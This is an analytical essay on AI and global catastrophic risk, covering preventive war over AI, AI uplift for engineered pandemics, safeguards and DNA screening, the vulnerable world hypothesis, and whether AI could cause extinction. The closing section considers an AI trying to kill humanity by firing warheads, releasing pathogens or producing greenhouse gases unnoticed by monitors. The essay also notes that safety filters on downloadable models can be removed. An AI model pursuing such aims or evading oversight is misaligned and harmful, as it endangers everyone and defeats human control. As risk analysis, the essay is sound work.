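An attack would probably delay the program rather than end it. Suppose a project needs 12 more months with all its chips, and a strike destroys three-quarters of them. The project would take 48 months on the remaining quarter. But if the victim replaced the lost chips after a year, it would already have done three months' worth of work and would need nine more months. The strike would have delayed it by nine months, and the attacker would then have to decide again whether to strike, this time facing an angrier rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that algorithms and hardware will keep improving, so developers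 may eventually be able to advance without huge data centers.

A war over AI could be enormously destructive, because the two leading AI countries both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless, but they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. Covert sabotage would be less dangerous for the attacker, especially if the victim couldn't tell who was responsible. But Mueller notes that attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage.

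Burdette and Demelash find that preventive war is relatively more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The two-period model suggests why. A state with only an even chance of winning today never gains by attacking, however weak it expects to become, but a state with a 0.9 chance today would attack if it expected its chance to fall below 0.8. A country that had just built AGI might be in the second position, with a high chance of winning now but expecting rivals to catch up. Its motive to attack would be stronger if its new weapons also protected it from retaliation.

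### Taiwan and the chip supply

A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes them for American designers such as Nvidia. China claims the island, and the United States might fight to defend it. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

China could slow American AI without attacking American territory by blockading Taiwan, which would stop the supply of new chips. Beijing could present the blockade as part of its long-running dispute over the island. But chips already installed in American data centers would keep working, so a blockade would do little to stop a project that was nearly finished. It would be most effective years before a breakthrough, when leaders would have the least reason to believe one was coming.

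Dependence on the same chip factories might also restrain both sides, since a war would probably shut them down. That restraint would weaken if China made more of its own chips. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, thinks China may do so, and that separate supply chains could leave the two countries with less incentive to negotiate.

In the 2024 expert survey, the median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion by 2030 at 25%. If an AI race raised that chance to 30%, the survey's forecast of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 would rise from 5% to roughly 5.4%, assuming that the invasion itself caused the higher risk.

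### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, argue for using the threat of attack to keep the peace. Under their model, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first covertly, then through open cyberattacks, and only as a last resort by bombing data centers. If every government expected this, none would have much reason to make the bid. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assesses the proposal.

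MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but it calls for an attack on a state that has not yet attacked anyone, whereas nuclear retaliation punishes an attack that has already happened. Hatz's review includes a proposal by Baum and colleagues that states threaten retaliation against anyone who attacks essential AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers could coexist. The two threats would weaken each other, since a government that could reliably protect its data centers this way would have little to fear from MAIM.

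One objection to MAIM is that nobody knows where the red line is. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves continuously, and a data center training a dangerous model may look the same from outside as one running ordinary services. Suppose that 5% of large data centers house a forbidden project, and that intelligence agencies recognize 90% of these but wrongly accuse 10% of the others. Only about a third of the accused data centers would house such a project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that MAIM works only if governments already believe in it. A government that saw AI as an ordinary industry might cross the line without realizing that others thought there was one.

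Developers could also hide projects or spread them across many sites. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers to discourage preventive attacks, but the same measures would weaken MAIM, which requires every project to stay vulnerable. If AI made computer networks very hard to hack, missiles might be the only way left to threaten a project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider that situation dangerously unstable, because a government that misjudged what was inside a data center might fire on it and start a nuclear crisis.

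Fear of retaliation might not stop a state that was already losing the AI race from sabotaging its rival's program. If each side wrecked the other's program, the side with the better one would lose more. Mueller compares the losing state to a chess player happy to trade a rook for the opponent's queen.

To reduce the risk of escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues would keep bombing as the last step. They also want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, and to build data centers far from cities. These measures would save lives if an attack came and might prevent some misunderstandings about the attacker's intentions, but they would not help a government find out what a data center was doing.

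They also argue that sabotage, or the threat of it, is cheaper and less likely to fail than trying to win an AI race. An unrestrained race carries its own risks, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether it or MAIM would bring a higher risk of nuclear escalation. They think MAIM could slow AI for a while and give governments time to find something better, but they don't expect it to last.

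Other writers want to reduce the danger without threatening attacks. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI weapons, whatever course the race takes. These preparations would make the United States less vulnerable if it fell behind, and so less tempted to attack.

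### Is racing in a country's interest?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. People who favor racing usually assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. But if both are true, a rival that is falling behind has a strong reason to attack the leader.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use payoffs to make a similar case. The table shows the payoffs they assign to one country. Values from the usual argument for racing are in brackets where they differ.

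| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 (4) | 1 (2) |

The bracketed values form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for both sides racing because of the risk of catastrophes, including preventive war. They also lower the payoff for racing alone because they doubt that it would bring a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

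The new values support that conclusion only narrowly. If the rival holds back, the country does equally well either way, and if the rival races, the country does better by racing too. So racing is still the better choice if there is any chance that the rival will race. But they also argue that cooperation might bring further benefits. If these raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, holding back would be better as long as the chance of the rival racing was below 50%. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, because each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

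The numbers are only illustrative, and they leave out how one country's choice affects the other's. In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but they warn that an American effort to win could persuade it to start.

### Could faster progress make war less likely?

Sarah Kreps, in the Perry World House collection, argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when states cannot judge each other's abilities or intentions. Kreps compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Moving faster would shorten that period if rivals could follow each other's progress through published test results and the size of their computing projects. AGI could then help leaders foresee how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

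Openness is a reasonable answer to wars that begin through misjudgment, but it doesn't solve the commitment problem. In the two-period model, both sides know everything about each other and still fight. More openness would let a declining state see its decline more clearly, and faster progress would speed up that decline. A race would also make openness harder to achieve, because competitors have good reasons to hide their best ideas.

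Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. In the same collection, Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to the truth, the period of uncertainty will be short, but rivals will also have little time to agree on what each may observe.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that economic growth from AI could also ease international tensions by making scarce things plentiful, but the effect depends on who gets the gains. If AI doubled the value of the second-period prize and the winner of a war could still take all of it, the declining state would attack if its later chance of winning fell below 0.4 rather than 0.2. Growth would then make war more tempting because the state would have more to lose by waiting. But if trade gave the declining state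 at least 0.2 in the second period, however weak it became, waiting would be worth at least 1.2, more than the 1.1 it could expect from war.

A promise of 0.2 that the rising state could not break would have the same effect. Rendall and colleagues think AGI might help countries make such promises. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose AI chips with a built-in processor that could let a country make verifiable claims about how it had used the chips and would use them in future. Rivals would first have to agree on a design that they all trusted.

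## Engineered pandemics and what AI changes for attackers and defenders

Most routes to nuclear war involve a government, because only governments own the weapons. A nuclear attacker also needs another warhead to destroy each additional city. An engineered pandemic, however, could start with one person in a laboratory and then spread by itself. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to more than a million new infections in the twentieth round of transmission.

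Deterrence is also weaker because the victim of a biological attack may not know whom to retaliate against. Satellites can detect where a missile was launched, but a virus may circulate for weeks before anyone notices it, and investigators may be unable to tell an attack from a laboratory accident or a natural outbreak. Scientists still disagree about the origin of Covid-19. The risk that a pandemic could kill their own citizens gives states another reason for restraint, but it would not stop someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible, and it may not stop every state. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably have offensive biological and chemical weapons programs, even though the Biological Weapons Convention bans the biological ones.

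### What uplift means

Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than with other sources alone. Most studies measure it by comparing people who have AI and the internet with people who have only the internet. That is the right comparison for judging AI as a whole, because a would-be attacker without AI could still read papers and watch videos.

Companies sometimes compare a new model with an existing one. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with help from either Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Reflection concluded that neither gave novices material uplift. The comparison alone cannot show this, because both groups had AI, and Reflection acknowledges that the sample was small and included a large outlier. Such comparisons can also hide gradual gains in ability. If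 each of five releases gives attackers 10% more ability than the last, every step looks minor, but the total increase is 61%.

### A model of the annual risk

For attacks by individuals and small groups, the annual risk is roughly

risk = N × a × s × w

N is the number of people with the technical ability, a is the share of them who try in a given year, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and w is the chance that the pathogen then spreads widely. The table uses invented numbers, starting with 100,000 capable people. The share who try each year is 1 in 10 million, an attempt has a 50% chance of success, and a pathogen from a successful attempt has a 20% chance of spreading widely. AI then gives another 900,000 people the technical ability.

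| Assumption about the newcomers | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| There are none | 0.1% |
| They are just like the original group | 1% |
| They are a tenth as likely to try | 0.19% |
| They are a tenth as likely to try and a tenth as likely to succeed | 0.11% |

In the last row, a tenfold increase in the number of capable people raises the risk by only 9%. AI could do more harm by helping people who already have the ability. If it raised their chance of success from 50% to 75%, the risk would grow by half, even if no one else gained the ability.

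*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025), a GovAI report, gives estimates for "lone wolf" attacks, meaning those by individuals or very small groups. In its baseline, about 89,000 people could engineer a suitable virus without anyone stopping them. Its AI scenario assumes that AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps plan the attack. This raises the number of capable people to about 981,000.

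The annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that most of the newly capable people are less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower median estimates, with the annual probability rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

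These estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to 13% a year. The number of people who would try is especially hard to estimate because bioterrorist attacks have been so rare. Righetti's baseline is 0.3 attempts a year per million biologists with laboratory doctorates, and 0.01 per million people without a science or engineering degree.

### From written tests to the laboratory

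In a RAND red-team exercise published in 2024, 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that OpenAI also found at most a mild, statistically insignificant benefit from GPT-4 among 100 participants. Both results are now mainly of historical interest because the models were much weaker than today's.

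AI models' test scores then rose quickly. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical questions about problems in virology laboratories. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the test's questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). A later OpenAI model scored above every human expert on each of four knowledge tests in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

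Novices can get some of this benefit. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the experts worked without AI and had at most 30 minutes per question. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so novices with AI still got most problems wrong. Language models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

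None of these studies involved laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial that did. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them worked with a harmless virus. Half had only the internet, and the others also had the leading language models with the safety filters turned off.

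The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

This result is weaker evidence against uplift than it looks, because so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold effect from 2025 models, but a twofold effect remains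 quite possible.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) disputes the common view that the trial proved hands-on skill was the obstacle. The team, from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In the DNA assembly task, 60 people with AI ordered materials, and the original analysis counted 56 as having ordered the right ones. But many had ordered several pieces of DNA, including wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 people used the wrong pieces and four used the wrong method.

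That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. If all 60 had made the right choices and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished the task. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly despite bad advice may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, many participants failed because of choices they could have made on a computer, where AI should help most. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

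Newer models still have trouble planning a complete experiment. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether they can design every step of a common DNA procedure. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 27% of its attempts to write a full protocol. With ten attempts per task, it solved 36 of the 50 protocol tasks at least once, but a user would need to recognize which attempt was right. The errors were often near misses that an experienced molecular biologist would catch but a novice might not. This suggests that people with some training gain more from AI than beginners do, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also argues. Hong and colleagues' trial has little bearing on people with some training, because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of experience in the relevant techniques.

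### How developers and governments rate the latest models

Anthropic judged in September 2026 that its Mythos 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June it had written that, without safeguards, the earlier Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" (Anthropic). MCNAIR reviewed the September judgment and knew of no automated test for novel weapons that Anthropic had added since May, when neither model had been released.

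Much of the evidence behind such judgments still comes from work on paper. In a virology planning trial of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, average scores ranged from 0.27 for the comparison group to 0.68 with Mythos Preview set up as an agent, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card. Participants who had help from Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used the older Opus 4.6. The trial shows that the model improved planning, but a plan with four critical failures would probably not work.

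OpenAI placed its ChatGPT agent in its "High" category for biological and chemical risk as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model belonged there. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that leading models had surpassed PhD-level scientists at troubleshooting experiments and could, with the right software tools, automate parts of laboratory work such as designing workable protocols. A developer that waits for proof from a laboratory trial may get it too late. The trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 tested models that were already out of date by then.

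### Biological design tools

Chatbots, which explain and plan in ordinary language, mainly affect how many people could make a known pathogen. Biological design tools are models that are trained on data such as DNA sequences and protein structures and propose new molecules. They might help a skilled team make a worse pathogen, one more likely to spread widely and kill more people. When Righetti adds the discovery of dangerous new viruses to the AI scenario, expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 50,000 a year. But someone still has to test the proposed molecules in a laboratory to find out whether they work.

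AI agents are making the distinction less clear because they can operate design tools for their users. SecureBio tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could use such tools to design proteins, and whether it could build new tools from published research. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading models matched or exceeded experts on tasks that combine biology and programming. One model also wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA. Manual skill matters less if a robot does the work, though few would-be attackers have such a robot.

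### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, drew on 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The nuclear experts' similar rate of 0.26% a year was for a threshold of 10 million deaths, a hundred times higher.

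The 1.5% figure is a poor guide to today's risk, even though models now beat individual experts on such tests. It depends on how far test scores carry over to the laboratory, which a later survey suggests experts overestimated. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters and specialists to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' trial. The median forecast was that 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without would complete the core tasks. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 40% and 30%. Respondents who took part a second time, after learning the results, lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their definition of such an outbreak included laboratory accidents, which AI could make more common by speeding up research.

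Respondents' median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. In that scenario, AI makes novices five times as likely to succeed but the risk only about doubles, which fits the view that technical ability is one of several factors. Respondents expected a repeat of the trial to find a success rate with AI of only 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts may be too low, since respondents made them before Rodriguez and colleagues traced many of the failures to bad advice that newer models no longer give.

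### Skill, materials and motive

Sceptics argue that the need for tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and find hard to write down, will keep stopping amateurs from making biological weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts to use such weapons in the early 1990s are not known to have made anyone ill.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks alone, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. Many people also have formal training, with American universities awarding 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022 alone. The reply is convincing about basic technique, but it accepts that expert judgment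 is a real barrier. The main dispute is whether AI can now supply that judgment. High scores on troubleshooting tests suggest that it partly can, but a novice still has to notice that something is wrong and describe it well enough to get a useful answer.

The trial by Hong and colleagues may overstate how many novices could finish a real project, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stockroom and did the steps as separate exercises. An attacker would need to set up a workspace and buy supplies without attracting attention, and would also have to complete the steps in sequence.

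Motive may be the largest obstacle, because very few people want to cause a pandemic and few of those are biologists. This is reassuring only as long as the necessary skills stay rare, and AI could give those skills to people who already have the motive. In the AI scenario, Righetti also doubles the share of people without biology doctorates who would try, which makes sense if more people would attempt an attack that looks easier.

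Skilled people may be the more urgent concern. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases. These cases do not prove that anyone was building a weapon, because the same research can have peaceful uses.

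### Safeguards in AI models

An analysis summarized in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) proposes nine layers of defense. Withholding information and materials might stop a lone attacker but usually not a state, which others would have to deter.

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and run separate filters, called classifiers, that block suspicious conversations. Intent is hard to judge because vaccine researchers and attackers ask many of the same questions. Suppose that one in 100,000 biology conversations is malicious, and that a filter catches 95% of these but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. In 10 million conversations, it would stop 95 malicious ones and about 100,000 legitimate ones. In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which stops an even larger share of legitimate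 questions than in this example. It offers its less restricted models only to vetted users.

Weaker safeguards may do little to stop people from getting sensitive information. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting it from the 2025 models despite their safeguards. Filters have probably improved since then, but they are voluntary in the United States. Gounder notes that no law required Anthropic to block the five cases.

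Safeguards are much less useful for models that anyone can download. A user with a copy can switch off the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer cannot monitor the user or withdraw the model. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, though a capable model may be able to work from research papers that the user supplies. Safeguards on the best closed models therefore mostly delay misuse until downloadable models reach the same ability. How useful that delay is depends on what other defenses governments and companies build in the meantime.

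### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening works no matter which AI the customer used, even a downloaded model without safeguards, so it covers the largest gap in AI companies' own defenses.

Screening software also has to keep up with AI design tools, which can propose altered sequences that no longer resemble the ones in a database. SecureBio tests whether new models can evade screening. Longterm Wiki's *Bioweapons*, a machine-compiled summary, says that screening catches 97% of threats now that developers have updated the software.

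Even if that figure is right, the share of the market that screens orders matters more. Suppose companies with 80% of the market screen their orders and catch 97% of dangerous ones. An attacker who picked a company at random would succeed 22% of the time, but one who looked for a company that doesn't screen would nearly always succeed. Improving the software from 97% to 99% would hardly change either rate. Legally requiring every company to screen would cut the random attacker's success rate to 3% and leave no unscreened company for the other to find. Gounder identifies gaps in DNA screening and in federal rules on risky research as weaknesses in the American system.

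Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought safeguards could bring the risk nearly back to its baseline even if AI reached the capabilities in question, according to Longterm Wiki. But nobody has tried these safeguards at full scale, and they may fail together, because an attacker skilled enough to deceive an AI company's filters may also be able to deceive a DNA supplier.

### Detection and vaccines

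Other defenses limit the damage after a pathogen is loose. Health authorities can look for unusual genetic material in sewage or samples from travelers, instead of waiting for hospitals to report a strange illness. If infections double every five days, detecting an outbreak 15 days earlier means the response begins with an eighth as many people infected. AI could help pick out an unfamiliar sequence from the large amount of harmless material in such samples, but only where someone collects them regularly.

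AI can speed up vaccine design too, but design is a small part of the delay. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public. American regulators authorized the vaccine 11 months later. Trials and manufacturing took nearly all of that time, so instant design would have shortened it by less than 2%. AI would help more if it led to vaccines against whole families of viruses, which companies could test before an outbreak. It could also help companies choose promising candidates and solve production problems, though trial participants would still need weeks to develop immunity.

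Masks and better ventilation can protect people from an airborne virus that nobody has identified. Governments can stockpile protective equipment before an attack and use it while researchers look for a vaccine. The equipment would also protect people during a natural pandemic, so the case for investing in it does not depend on how much AI helps attackers.

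## Whether faster technological progress raises or lowers total risk

If AI sped up research in general, vaccines and weapons would both arrive sooner. Total risk could then fall even if one danger got worse, or rise even if one danger eased. A RAND assessment of six hazards, including AI, nuclear war and severe pandemics, found that the overall risk of global catastrophe has grown in recent years and will probably keep growing over the next decade. Faster progress could bring worse dangers sooner, or it could help people get past the present ones.

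### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world greatly changes how it polices and governs itself. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people, over 100 times the death threshold used in the main survey of nuclear experts.

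Today's world is in what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition, which has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing crimes that almost everyone condemns. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. A black ball could devastate civilization in four ways, but only if the world stays in this condition.

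| Type | How the technology leads to devastation | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker |
| 2b | A great many people gain from slightly harmful acts whose effects add up | Global warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
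| 0 | An invention carries a danger that its users have overlooked | A physics experiment that converts the planet into "strange matter" |

An engineered pathogen would come closest to Type 1. If five semi-skilled people could build a bomb in a year, most cities might still survive, but a pathogen made with the same effort could kill billions in one release. AI that tracked missile submarines would belong to Type 2a.

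Experts have made the kind of mistake that Type 0 involves. In 1954, American scientists expected a test bomb called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Before the first nuclear test, in 1945, physicists had calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. They were right, but Bostrom considers it lucky that the error was in the Castle Bravo calculation rather than this one.

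Bostrom considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. History is little evidence either way, because it would look the same so far whether the first technology that destroys civilization by default were a century away or didn't exist. The hypothesis also doesn't specify when such a technology would arrive, so it doesn't by itself imply that AI will cause devastation soon.

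### Would surveillance make the world safer?

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, far more effective policing and stronger global governance. Stopping all invention would be a catastrophe in itself. Changing motives would help little against Type 1 dangers. If the number of attackers needed to cause devastation could be anywhere from one to 100,000, with each factor of ten equally likely, halving the number of willing attackers would prevent it in only about 6% of cases.

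The remaining options are policing and governance. Bostrom illustrates how far policing might have to go with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and alerts officers to anything suspicious. The system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks because he considers them well known.

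The greatest drawback is that whoever controlled the system could use it to crush all opposition. A tyranny with that power might never fall, so a system built to prevent a possible catastrophe could cause a permanent one. Constant surveillance might also radicalize people and create more of the attackers it was meant to stop.

The system might also not work well enough. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty, or at least 8,000 people. If the system stopped 99.9% of them, eight would still succeed. Civilization could survive the loss of eight cities, but perhaps not eight pathogen releases that could each kill billions. If the software wrongly flagged each person once a decade, officers would have more than 2 million false alerts to check every day.

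Surveillance of citizens also does nothing to restrain governments. Bostrom accepts this, which is why he argues that global governance is needed as well.

Measures narrower than universal surveillance would restrict freedom much less. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some biology laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies synthesize DNA instead of letting anyone buy the machines. Such measures work when a weapon requires scarce skills, equipment or materials, as nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium. The case for universal surveillance therefore depends on how likely it is that a devastating weapon could be made without any of these.

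### A century of progress in a decade

AI could greatly speed up the invention of new technologies, including dangerous ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but they estimate that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. Once the two totals are comparable, total research effort would grow at roughly AI's pace. The new weapons they expect include bioweapons, drone swarms, nanotechnology and weapons nobody has yet anticipated.

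MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the effect on decisions by imagining the past century at ten times the speed. In this version, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a course "filled with far more risks". AI advisers could help, but people would still think at the same speed, and many institutions would keep their old schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that fast progress would be harder to manage, but not that it would be worse overall.

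Bottlenecks could limit how much AI speeds up technological progress. If AI cannot shorten 30% of the work behind new technology, because someone must build a factory or wait for an experiment, progress can become at most 3.3 times faster. To fit a century of progress into a decade, AI would have to speed up more than 90% of the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the greatest acceleration in fields such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

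Such bottlenecks are only partly reassuring, because they may slow protection more than attack. For example, a vaccine has to go through human trials, which an attacker releasing a pathogen can skip. Slower progress overall could therefore come with a worse balance between protection and attack.

### State risk and transition risk

State risk grows the longer the world stays in a dangerous condition, such as having large nuclear arsenals. Transition risk occurs once, when a dangerous technology arrives. Faster progress can reduce state risk by ending the dangerous condition sooner, but it may increase transition risk if people have less time to prepare for each invention.

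Suppose the state risk of a catastrophe is 0.2% a year. Ten dangerous inventions are still to come, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe when it arrives, and after the last one the world is safe. If the inventions take a century to arrive, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.998¹⁰⁰ × 0.99¹⁰, or 74%, so the total risk is 26%.

| Time for all ten inventions | Risk per invention | Total risk |
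|---|---|---|
| A century | 1% | 26% |
| A decade | 1% | 11% |
| A decade | 2% | 20% |
| A decade | 3% | 28% |

Compressing the century's progress into a decade more than halves the total risk if the faster pace doesn't make each invention riskier. It still lowers the total risk as long as each invention becomes less than about 2.8 times as risky.

The break-even point depends heavily on the state risk. If nuclear war were the only state risk, the median nuclear expert's estimate of 0.26% a year would put it at 3.3 times, and the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.05% would put it at 1.4 times. People who think the present is already fairly safe should therefore accept much less haste.

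The example favors faster progress by assuming that the state risk ends with the tenth invention. But nuclear arsenals will not disappear just because science advances. If the state risk continues at 0.2% a year, the total risk over the century is 26% on either schedule, and it rises to 33% if haste doubles the risk of each invention. New inventions can also add to state risk, as the atomic bomb did.

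Stopping progress altogether would avoid all ten inventions and leave an 18% risk over the century, less than the 26% on the slow schedule. But that risk would keep accumulating, passing the fast schedule's 11% total after 60 years and the slow schedule's total after about 150.

### Could AI cause human extinction?

Economists who study growth and risk usually count only existential catastrophes, meaning extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. A three-person team at RAND asked in 2025 whether AI could bring about extinction if it tried. The team's leader, Michael Vermeer, describes the findings in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

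Even if AI fired every nuclear warhead in the world, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably not kill everyone, because people are too numerous and too scattered. The team considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but a pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The team thought several pathogens together might come close to killing everyone, but AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.

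Speeding up ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, since people could move toward the poles. But a few hundred megatons of much more potent greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. AI would have to have these gases made without international monitors noticing.

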